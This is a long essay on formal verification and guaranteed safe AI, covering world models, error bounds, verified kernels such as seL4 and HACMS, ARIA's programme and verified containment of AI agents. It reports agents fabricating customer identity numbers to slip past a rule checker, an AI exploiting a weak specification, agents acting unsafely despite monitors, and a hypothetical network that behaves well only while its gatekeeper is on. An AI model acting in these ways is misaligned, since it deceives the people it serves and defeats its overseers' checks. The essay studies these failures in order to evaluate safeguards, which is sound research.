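Suppose nobody has an equation for the tank's pump, so engineers train a small network to predict the inflow from the pump's setting. Demand again varies between 0.5 and 1.5. Let p be the predicted inflow, and suppose the real inflow is always within e of it. The level after a minute then lies between x + p − e − 1.5 and x + p + e − 0.5, so the gatekeeper has to require

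1.5 + e − x ≤ p ≤ 10.5 − e − x.

The settings give predictions p from 0 to 2. When the tank is empty, p must be at least 1.5 + e, and when it is full, p can be at most 0.5 − e. Each is possible only if e is at most 0.5. At levels in between, the conditions are easier to meet, so a permitted action exists at every safe level if and only if e is at most 0.5.

A smaller error also permits a wider range of actions by the network that runs the pump. At a level of 9.2, the highest permitted prediction is 1.3 if the model is exact and 1.0 if e is 0.3.

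If e is 0.6, the guarantee fails at every starting level, not just near the edges. At full power the real inflow could be as low as 1.4 while households draw 1.5, so the tank could lose 0.1 a minute whatever the gatekeeper does. Keeping the level near the middle only delays the problem, since from a level of 5 the model guarantees only that the tank can be kept from running dry for 50 minutes.

So everything depends on how anyone knows e. A proof might go as follows. Engineers measure the inflow at 21 settings, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, with a meter that is accurate to 0.02. At those settings the network's predictions differ from the readings by at most 0.1. Any other setting is within 0.05 of a measured one. If the real inflow changes by at most 1.5 for each unit of the setting, and the network's prediction by at most 1.2, then

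e ≤ 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.255.

This is well below 0.5. A verifier can establish the figure of 1.2 from the weights, which is easier because the network is small. But the figure of 1.5 is a claim about the pump, so no analysis of the network can show whether it is true. If a worn valve makes the inflow drop by 0.6 between two neighbouring settings, the claim is false and the real error may exceed 0.5.

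With only one setting to vary, the engineers could have drawn straight lines between their measurements instead of using a network. Networks become attractive when the inflow depends on several variables, such as temperature, voltage and the pump's age, but the proof then needs far more measurements. Measuring every combination of 21 values for each of five variables takes about 4 million readings.

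Most developers would therefore estimate e from a sample, for instance with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The engineers record the network's error in, say, 999 randomly chosen minutes that they didn't use for training. If the next minute is drawn in the same way, each of the 1,000 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the recorded errors is at most one in 1,000. If the largest recorded error was 0.3, the engineers can use e = 0.3 for that minute with 99.9 per cent confidence.

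This works for a network of any size, since it treats the network as a black box. If a statistical guarantee is good enough, there is no need for the learned part to be small. But it is much weaker than a proof:

- It allows an error above 0.3 in about one minute in 1,000, or between one and two minutes a day, and a much lower rate would take far more data.
- It is an average over all minutes. If the pump runs at full power in only one minute in 1,000, the prediction could be wrong every time it does, and an almost empty tank depends on exactly that setting.
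- It assumes that future minutes resemble the recorded ones. A new network in charge of the pump may prefer settings that the old one seldom used.

The table-tennis simulator contains three springs that its designers fitted to data. These springs are a much smaller learned part than any neural network in the verification competition, but they have no certified error bound either. Getting one would require knowing how far the rubber's behaviour can differ from the springs' at every speed, angle and spin, which can't be learned from the fact that the springs are simple.

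As with the leak, a runtime monitor would detect a large error in the pump model only after it had happened, which is too late if the tank is almost empty.

### Recognising what nobody has defined

Some specifications refer to things that people recognise easily but can't define mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues place these at level 4 of their scale, where the specification is written in logic but neural networks connect some of its terms to physical reality. An example would be "the car never hits a pedestrian", where a network decides from camera pictures what counts as a pedestrian.

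If a self-driving car's world model uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, a verifier could prove, at best, that the car never hits anything the network classifies as a pedestrian. If the network fails to recognise a woman carrying a large mirror, the proof doesn't rule out the car hitting her. Proving that the network recognises everyone would first require a precise definition of which images show a pedestrian. Anyone who could write that definition as a program could use the program instead of the network.

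A classifier lacks a definition to be checked against whether it has 1,000 weights or a billion, and the smaller one will probably miss more people. Line 3 of the argument fails here because there is no statement to prove, so a better verifier wouldn't help.

One way around the problem is to state the requirement for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we may be able to formalise the safety of a driverless car even if nobody can define correct object detection formally. The car might have to avoid every solid object in its path, whether or not the object is a person. It would then also brake for some harmless objects, such as empty cardboard boxes, which is the usual drawback of an over-approximation.

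The detector still has to notice the object in time, but this requirement is now precise. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the detector reports any stationary obstacle within half a second of its coming within 15 metres, the car travels at most 5 metres before braking, which leaves at least the 10 metres it needs. The verifier can prove this from the laws of motion without examining the detector's weights.

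Computer scientists call such a requirement a contract. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general theory of how to combine contracts, which ARIA funded. Each component comes with an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. Let φ describe the component's safe states. Two things have to be proved for each component:

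- If the state satisfies φ and the input satisfies α, the next state also satisfies φ.
- If the state satisfies φ, the output satisfies γ.

When engineers connect the components, they also have to prove that each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and from what they assume about the outside world. In the tank, the gatekeeper's proof assumes that the pump model's error is at most 0.5. A guarantee that the error is at most 0.3 satisfies that assumption, but a guarantee of at most 0.6 is too weak, even if it is true. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

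Contracts let engineers verify a large system in pieces, but someone still has to show that each piece keeps its contract. The car's detector might process ten pictures a second, so it breaks the contract only if it misses an obstacle in five pictures in a row. If it missed obstacles in 1 per cent of pictures and the misses were independent, it would miss all five once in 10 billion sets. But the five pictures are almost identical. A detector that overlooks a person in dark clothes at night in one picture is likely to overlook them in all five, so the true rate could be close to 1 per cent.

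In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and three colleagues showed how to derive a contract for a perception network automatically. Their method leaves the network out of the analysis and works out which sequences of its outputs would keep the whole system safe. They applied it to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Developers can train and test the network against the contract, or build a runtime monitor from it. The contract specifies what the network has to achieve, but the evidence that the network achieves it still comes mostly from tests.

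### Why the learned parts tend to grow

The tank's pump needs only a very small network, but Ammann's argument also has to hold for the much more complex systems that ARIA's programme aims to cover. Ammann lists robots in human environments, medical devices, epidemics and the climate among the possible applications. One of the programme's stated goals is to extend formal methods from pure software to systems whose behaviour depends on learned components.

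Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write world models by hand for settings they control, such as the inside of an aircraft. For systems that deal directly with people, the economy or fragile ecosystems, they expect that machine learning may have to produce the model. In their example of a driverless car, experts write some parts of the world model and developers train others on data.

They also suggest keeping the model small by using nondeterminism to allow for anything a person might do, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a general artificial intelligence. In the example of the car, this could mean assuming that anyone on the pavement may step into the road at up to 3 metres a second. Developers can write that assumption down without training a network. But the car may take two and a half seconds to stop, and a person could cover 7.5 metres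 in that time. The car would have to slow down for everyone within that distance of its path, so it would crawl along a busy street. A network that predicted who was about to cross would let it drive faster, and a larger network would probably predict better. Developers who want a useful car therefore have a reason to add learned parts and then enlarge them.

In the paper, Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues propose training large networks to estimate how probable different theories of the world are given the data, and they expect the estimates to improve as the networks grow. This seems to conflict with Ammann's statement that only small networks would be involved, but the two are compatible if the large network only helps to build the model. If it writes an equation for the tank and an engineer then audits the equation, the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, just as checking a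 proof doesn't depend on the weights of the system that wrote it.

The weights do matter if the verifier uses the network's probabilities directly. Suppose a large network estimates the chance that the tank has a leak at one in 10,000, when the data support one in 100. If leaks are the main danger, the calculated risk of running dry will be about 100 times too low, although every step of the calculation is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues propose estimating the network's error by sampling, or continuing to train the network while the system runs. Both may reduce the error, but neither gives a proven limit on it after a finite time.

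A larger network is useful for a proof only if the verifier can prove a tight enough bound on its error. Suppose a large network predicts the pump's inflow to within 0.1 in every test, but the smallest error bound anyone can prove for it is 0.6. A cruder network is wrong by up to 0.3 in the same tests, but somebody has proved that its error never exceeds 0.4. The gatekeeper can protect the tank indefinitely only with the cruder network.

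## What has been built, and what does AI theorem proving change?

The water tank is an invented system with one equation. Among real systems, formal verification has its best record in software, which people write and can rewrite when a proof fails. Guarantees about physical systems are much rarer. They are easy to confuse with guarantees about software, because verified software often runs inside a physical machine.

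### A verified kernel in a helicopter

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. A bug in it can give an attacker control of the whole computer. The Australian research group Data61, then called NICTA, wrote the seL4 microkernel in about 10,000 lines of C code and proved that the code does what its specification requires. The proof rules out classes of error such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The team also proved that seL4 enforces its access rules, that it can stop two groups of programs from interfering with each other, and that the machine code behaves like the C code, so the guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct.

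*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct, plus nine spent improving the proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of code. Other verified programs took less effort.

| Program | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (microkernel) | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 10 per cent slower than an unverified kernel on a standard test |
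| CompCert (C compiler) | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | its output runs 12 per cent slower than that of a common compiler with standard optimisation |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 of code and proof | under 5 | 80 per cent of the speed of a simple unverified one |
| certiKOS (hypervisor) | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | less than twice as slow on most tests |

Fisher and colleagues think seL4 took more work than CompCert partly because seL4's specification is longer. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves like the source program, but nobody can state briefly what a microkernel should do.

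The American military research agency DARPA then tried such software in vehicles. Its programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), first gave a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that it dropped every message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller. An enemy could still jam the radio. The red team got another six weeks, this time with all the source code, and could not break in.

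For a harder test, the researchers gave the quadcopter two processors, one to control the flight and a mission computer to handle communications and flight plans. They put seL4 on the mission computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including all the code for communicating with the ground station, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with camera software. Boeing did much the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They wrecked the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

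Fisher led HACMS, so this is the organisers' own account of their success. But the red team had more access than most real attackers would, which makes its failure good evidence. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks such as rowhammer.

CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, shows a similar pattern. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. CompCert had some bugs too, but they were in a part that its developers hadn't verified and in their model of the hardware. In the verified middle of the compiler, the team used six years of processor time without finding the kind of errors that every other compiler had.

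### From the software to the aircraft

None of these proofs showed that the helicopter would stay in the air. A proof that valid commands reach the motor controller doesn't cover the wind, the fuel or a pilot's bad judgement.

The last phase of HACMS came closest to a gatekeeper for a physical system. The researchers added a geofence, a program that overrides all other commands when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. They proved that the program was correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside the permitted area despite attacks from malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic and from a camera with malware already installed.

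Even a correct geofence keeps a helicopter inside only if it acts early enough. If the helicopter flies at 40 metres per second and needs five seconds to turn back, the geofence has to intervene at least 200 metres before the boundary, and more in a tailwind. Those figures come from flight mechanics and test flights, and a proof about the software has to assume them.

Dickson argued that proofs of safety for physical systems would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, we should be able to name several. But DNA synthesis machines come with no proof that they can't make smallpox, nor drones with any proof that they can't crash. Ammann points to current or near-future applications in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. The two positions are compatible, because those applications can concern much narrower properties. For example, engineers can prove that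 a signalling system never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track, but that proof doesn't cover a train whose brakes fail.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024, was meant to produce better examples. Its original thesis was that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and that demonstrating this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to fund tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

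ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. By November 2025 it had cancelled that part, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

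The £18 million went to the tools instead. Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, wrote in her May 2026 thesis that it was also changing course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The programme has since invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each result. As of November 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the first winners.

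Much of the rest is theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theoretical projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. According to ARIA, at least seven have closed. The work has produced published mathematics, such as the theory of contracts between components, and ARIA also helped to fund the neural certificates for digital circuits. Even with a language for stating guarantees about a power grid, someone would still have to prove them.

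The application projects would test the original idea. One is SAGEflex, an Oxford project on AI agents for "grid-edge flexibility", which usually means adjusting when equipment such as home batteries and car chargers draws power. Longterm Wiki, a database that tracks grants in AI safety, listed it as active in spring 2026 and quoted a statement that the first-phase application projects would run to their scheduled end. Ammann's thesis names energy, transport, medical devices and clinical trials among the possible uses but cites no result from any of them. She cites seL4 and HACMS as evidence that verified components hold up in real systems, and Dalrymple also relied on HACMS in his interview. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so the applications may still produce evidence.

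ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because AI was improving too fast, not because a gatekeeper had let something dangerous through, so the change of course doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. The judgement about international agreement is political, but it weakens the case for the original plan, since a gatekeeper protects nobody from a developer who chooses not to use one. The programme has also moved to cybersecurity, the field where world models are easiest to write. Dalrymple gave urgency and faster feedback as the reasons, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems. But the hardest claim, that people can write sound and useful models of complicated physical systems, will now be tested later, if at all.

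### The lock that nobody can pick

Hatfield-Dodds had already called the approach "vaporware", meaning a product that people advertise but never deliver, in an early 2025 comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper that named guaranteed safe AI was less than a year old, nobody had promised a major project for 2024, and several researchers were deliberately waiting for better AI tools.

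By then he had a bet on the question. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, had listed 14 useful projects, one of them a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that no one would succeed. Omohundro declined, saying that he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, with $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The main terms are:

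- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a mechanical lock design with a formal proof that nobody can pick it by mechanical means, and somebody has made at least three matching copies.
- If the locks exist, his opponent wins if credible experts have tried and failed to pick one by the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were made, each side gives half its stake to charity.

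The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. At these stakes, the opponent breaks even with about a 9 per cent chance of winning. In a later comment, the opponent put the chance below 10 per cent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

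The lock is a good test because it is about as simple as a physical security device can be. It contains no neural network, and anyone can take it apart and measure it. The proof would still need a definition of picking. One participant asked whether using a purpose-built device that did something no locksmith had thought of would count as picking, and another replied that settling such questions was a large part of the work. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that probing the keyhole would reveal nothing about the right key.

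If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence that the project was a low priority than that it was impossible. It would still count against the view that physical guarantees are close, since advocates chose the project themselves and had more than two years.

### What AI provers make cheaper

Theorem proving has gone much better for the advocates. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs that Lean can check.

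Lean is a proof assistant, a program with a small core, or kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A language model can write a proof, see where the kernel rejects it, and try again thousands of times. Nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel checks the proof. Developers can also train models on whether the kernel accepts their proofs. Dalrymple argues that this check will be much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests. A program meant to sort lists of numbers can pass tests on 50 lists by storing the 50 answers, but a proof that it sorts correctly has to cover every list.

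AI theorem proving also helps with software. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described "vericoding", in which an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The success rate was 82 per cent in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the difference. On the related task of automatic verification, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These figures are from November 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Tegmark's team was also using the method on the messaging app Signal, which is a better test than a benchmark because the parts of a real app have to work together.

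A prototype described in the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* is close to a gatekeeper for code. Before a program may call a dangerous function, such as one that opens a file, the language model that wrote the program has to prove that the call is safe. The test case was "path traversal", an attack in which a request that appears to be for a file in a public folder leads to a private one. On its first attempt, the model produced code that provably avoids this. Users don't have to write a specification, because the tool works out what the model must prove for each dangerous call. This suits hazards that many programs share, but the tool can't work out requirements specific to one program, such as what a particular hospital's software should do.

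Reducing the work needed for proofs changes which software is worth verifying. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving a program of a million lines correct would take 1,100 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the code. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, and recommend verifying only the most important parts of a system. If AI can do most of the proving, the main task becomes deciding what to prove.

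This favours the world-model route for a reason that also applies to ordinary software. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because a programmer who knows that a proof is needed can choose a design that is easier to prove. An AI system that writes both program and proof can do this at every line, and in a gatekeeper's cycle, a system that can't prove one action safe can propose another. A trained network doesn't allow this, because its weights come from a process that took no account of proofs, and changing them to make a proof easier risks changing what the network does.

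AI can also help prove properties of a network's weights. It helped build the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, and it may find the explanations that compact proofs require. But it can't shorten a proof that has to be long. If the shortest proof of a property has 10^18 steps, a checker that handles a billion steps a second would take about 32 years to check it, however quickly the AI found it.

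### What a better prover leaves undone

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof takes one line. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A person writing the program by hand would probably never exploit this omission. An AI system searching for the program that is easiest to prove correct might find it at once, so better provers make mistakes in specifications more dangerous.

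AI systems can also help people find those mistakes. Ammann suggests having them produce surprising examples that a draft specification allows. Anyone who saw the empty list would notice what was missing. This works when people recognise a wrong result on sight, which is harder for a power grid than for a list. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects, a participant with experience in cryptography said researchers in that field had needed decades to define much simpler security concepts. The participant asked why attacks by AI would be easier to define.

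Writing world models should also take less work. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft formal models, much as they already draft programs, and to search the scientific literature for hypotheses. An assistant that had read thousands of reports on water tanks would probably suggest adding a leak to the tank's equation, but it couldn't tell from those reports whether this particular tank was leaking.

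Ammann doesn't want AI to write the models on its own, because the guarantee would then depend on that AI's honesty and competence. If it left out one valve, by accident or on purpose, a dangerous action could look safe. People therefore have to audit the models, and Ammann accepts that as proofs become automatic, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her thesis also leaves open how much AI can help if its alignment turns out to be unreliable.

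Dickson had predicted this imbalance. He thought AI would help with proving, but that modelling and specification would be harder, and that if solving them took a superintelligent system, the help would come too late. The results of 2026 support his prediction about proving. In response to his concern about needing superintelligence, Ammann argues that narrow AI assistants would be enough and that people can check their work. The kernel checks proofs, but nobody has an equivalent for world models, which would be a small program that accepts a model only if it leaves out nothing that can happen.

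Making proofs easier to produce may also make it harder to know what a "verified" product guarantees. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the same critics had published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries a week before the dispute over libcrux's verified code. Even if the verified code had no bugs, a customer using the whole library would be exposed to bugs in the unverified parts.

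### The computers that run AI

Verified software might also protect the computers that AI runs on. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks, opened a debate in June on whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs".

HACMS suggests how such software might contain an AI agent. An agent in a sealed partition would be in much the same position as the red team with administrator rights on the Linux system. If the kernel's proof holds, nothing the agent does inside the partition will let it reach the programs that monitor it or the files that hold its weights. The proof doesn't cover the outputs that the partition is meant to let through, so an agent that writes to people could still mislead them. Large models also run on many graphics processors with complicated software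 of their own, and verifying a kernel of 10,000 lines does not make that software correct.

In the discussion of Ammann's defence, one participant objected that better software security would be welcome but isn't really a plan for AI safety. Another replied that the leading companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that safeguards on a model are of little use once someone else has a copy. Verified infrastructure could make theft harder, but it would protect safe and dangerous models equally, because the proof covers who can read or change the weights, not how the model behaves.

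## Which uses of AI does each kind of guarantee leave out?

Proofs about a network's weights work only for small networks whose inputs have clear meanings, such as the aircraft networks, so they leave out every large model. A guarantee relative to a world model can apply to a large model, but it leaves out uses where nobody can write down what the AI's actions may cause and which results are acceptable.

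### Power grids and chatbots

Ammann thinks the world-model approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Her examples include managing power grids, supply chains and research processes. She considers the approach a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out across a large number of people.

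An engineer can plan for a city's electricity demand without predicting what any one household will do. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, about 10,000 kettles will be on, drawing 20 megawatts, and the chance of more than 10,500 is below one in a million. Households don't act independently at half-time in a big football match, when many people boil kettles at once, but the engineer can allow for this by assuming a wider range of demand. Averaging doesn't help in the same way with a chatbot, because it talks to one person at a time and may harm that person.

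On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann said that the framework was not meant to produce a verifiably safe chatbot. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber preferred to say "not yet". He described an "oil spot strategy", in which researchers start with infrastructure and software and extend their world models as AI makes the work easier. He was unsure whether the models could ever cover human interactions. So far the work has expanded towards software, with ARIA (2025) widening its toolkit from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware.

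### What people use AI for

Anthropic (2026) classified the outputs people get from Claude in its June Economic Index report. The table's first two columns give the report's figures for some common outputs, and the other two give examples of what a proof could and could not cover.

| Output | Share of conversations | What somebody might prove | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 17% | a calculation is correct | the explanation as a whole is true |
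| Documents and reports | 15% | the totals add up | the report doesn't mislead its readers |
| Guidance | 11% | very little | following the advice does no harm |
| Code and other technical work | about 17% | the program meets its specification | the specification is what the user needs |

These figures come from one company's chat and office products and leave out Claude Code, its programming tool, so they understate how much people use AI for software. But they show how much of ordinary use has no formal definition of success. Use is also spread across many tasks. In the March edition of the index, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up only 19 per cent of use (Anthropic, 2026), so perfect world models for all ten would leave out the other 81 per cent.

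A year before the June report, most people used Claude by chatting with it. More of its sessions are now long tasks that it carries out as an agent. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. People therefore have fewer chances to notice a mistake before the agent acts on it.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents. They found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though newer models may do better. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

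A proof can fail to protect a user if the user's instruction is mistranslated into a formal rule. Suppose a user tells an agent not to spend more than £500 without asking, and the formal rule limits each purchase instead of the total. The agent can then make ten purchases of £100, and a checker will correctly approve every one. Dantas and colleagues also found that the guarantees from runtime checks cover only single steps or short sequences. Even if the rule limited the total, a checker that kept no record of earlier purchases would miss the overspending.

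### Do many narrow guarantees add up?

Hatfield-Dodds complained about the programme's combination of closed domains and frontier AI, and Ammann's defence includes both. She wrote that the programme targets AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology, but also that it doesn't suit problems that depend on individual behaviour. These statements are consistent only if people stop talking freely to such systems and use them for tasks with a formal specification. A commenter asked her to say so outright if that was the plan, and to estimate how much economically valuable work would remain. Anthropic's figures suggest that the remaining work would be a small share of today's conversations, though it could be a larger share of their value.

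Ammann replies that many narrow applications can add up. Each world model covers one domain, but researchers can use the same general method to build models for grids, then factories, then laboratories. She expects the main strategic benefit to come from securing critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage that any hostile person or AI could do.

This is a good answer for infrastructure. A sound gatekeeper on a water company's pumps makes the company safer whether or not chatbots are safe. But many narrow guarantees don't combine into one for a general assistant, which can move between domains within a single conversation. It might help somebody plan a delivery route, interpret a medical test and write to a former partner, and only the first resembles Ammann's examples. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint therefore applies to anyone who presents the approach as a way to make such assistants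 safe, which Ammann does not.

### Can verified systems compete?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said he would happily use verified software wherever it outperforms machine learning. But he expected that people would keep using machine learning for everything else, and that somebody would have to deal with the risks.

Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a large model can work behind a gatekeeper. He claims such a system could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an AI with goals of its own. His claim is plausible for a railway timetable but not for a letter of condolence, because nobody can formally specify what makes such a letter good.

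Checks can also make a system less useful where rules do exist. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that change airline bookings and retail orders under written rules. A language model checked each proposed action and sent back any that broke a rule. With the fullest checks, the model intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 per cent of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks within the rules. They often invented a customer's identity number to get past the identity check. After a blocked action, they completed the task at most 21 per cent of the time. The checked systems also processed 2 to 2.8 times as much text as a plain agent.

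These results are weak evidence of how much a real gatekeeper would interfere with an AI's work. The checker was the same small model in a second role, it proved nothing, and after three rejections the system carried out the last proposal anyway. A frontier model would probably recover from a refusal more often. The experiment does show that a system can block bad actions and still fail to do the work customers pay for.

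Ammann argues, however, that world models can reduce costs, because engineers can reuse a model of a power grid for every later AI system, whereas testers have to repeat their evaluations for each new one. This should help most in domains that change slowly and where the law or an insurer already requires evidence of safety. A company choosing software to draft emails has less reason to wait for a proof.

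### From tool to agent

Some advocates hope to avoid dangerous agents by building only tools, which answer questions and don't act. Hatfield-Dodds calls this approach unstable because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by writing a short loop. The loop asks the tool for the best action as robot commands, sends those commands to the robot, reports the result to the tool and asks again. In his view, this trivial loop is the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

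A gatekeeper that sits on the machine still works when a question-answering model is used in a loop. If somebody connects the model to the water tank and asks it for a pump setting every minute, the gatekeeper blocks any setting that could cause an overflow. But the loop defeats a plan that relies on the model remaining a tool, because the user can connect the model to a machine that has no gatekeeper.

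Omohundro largely accepts this. In early 2025 he wrote that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, because governments could regulate them. But he added that recent results suggested even models on phones might be able to cause harm. He therefore wants to protect the infrastructure that an agent might attack, whoever runs the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports estimates that models with freely downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models. Anyone who downloads one can add a loop and leave out the developer's safeguards.

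Omohundro's answer moves the guarantee from the AI system to the things it might damage. The owners of those things have to install the protection, and an attacker can look for owners who haven't. No such protection exists for people an agent might deceive.

### Channels without a gatekeeper

Even so, a proof can cover part of what a general language-model agent does. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small program that passes a model's requests to other software. They treated the model as a source of arbitrary requests of four fixed types, and proved that PocketFlow reads files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The computer checked the proof for each path through the program in under three seconds. Because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, it holds however capable or hostile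 the model is.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can affect the outside world solely through the menu of approved tools. A direct network connection, a bug in the operating system or a hardware fault could let it bypass the menu. The menu must also be narrow. If one approved tool runs any command the agent types, the rule "use only approved tools" permits almost anything. Moon and Varshney acknowledge both limits and recommend isolating the agent by other means as well.

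Their tests turned up a less obvious gap. They used language models to write the formal models and proofs, and in some runs the formal model never filled in the record that a safety rule referred to. A rule such as "every file on this list is inside the folder" is true when the list is empty, so the proof succeeded without protecting anything. The specification still passed all three of their automatic quality checks.

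Permitted messages can still mislead people. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee because these depend on what the words mean.

When an agent can use a whole desktop computer, developers often use another AI model to check its actions. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a test of an agent on ordinary computer tasks with added hazards, such as the chance to overwrite a file. The agent reached its goal unsafely in 37.8 per cent of runs without a checker and 33.3 per cent with one. These percentages imply only about 45 runs, so the exact difference is unreliable, but the checker clearly failed to prevent most of the unsafe runs.

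### Deception and aims

Suppose two networks propose identical settings for the tank's pump whenever the gatekeeper is on. If it were off, one would keep proposing the same settings and the other would flood the tank. Checking their proposals while the gatekeeper is on cannot distinguish the two networks, but the tank is equally safe with either as long as the gatekeeper works. The difference matters when an engineer switches the gatekeeper off for repairs, or when the network also writes the reports she relies on.

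Checking whether an action breaks a stated rule requires only the action and the world model, and checking whether a statement is false requires only the facts. Neither requires looking inside the network. Checking whether the network is lying is harder, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. They differ in what information the network had and how it used it. The network's aims are also hard to check, since many different aims would produce the same good behaviour during a test.

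A model's behaviour still provides some evidence. A model that tells investigators one thing and users another is suspect, and researchers can design experiments to expose such contradictions. But the results are less trustworthy when a model recognises that it is being tested, and Casper and Mindermann think studying models' psychology is unlikely to support very strong assurances. Evidence from a model's internals would therefore be most valuable for questions about deception and aims, where checks on outputs are weakest.

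That evidence can fall short of proof. Suppose 1 per cent of models are deceptive, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity flags 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. About 15 per cent of the flagged models would then be deceptive, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the unflagged ones. That would be enough to decide which models to investigate, though it wouldn't guarantee anything about any particular model.

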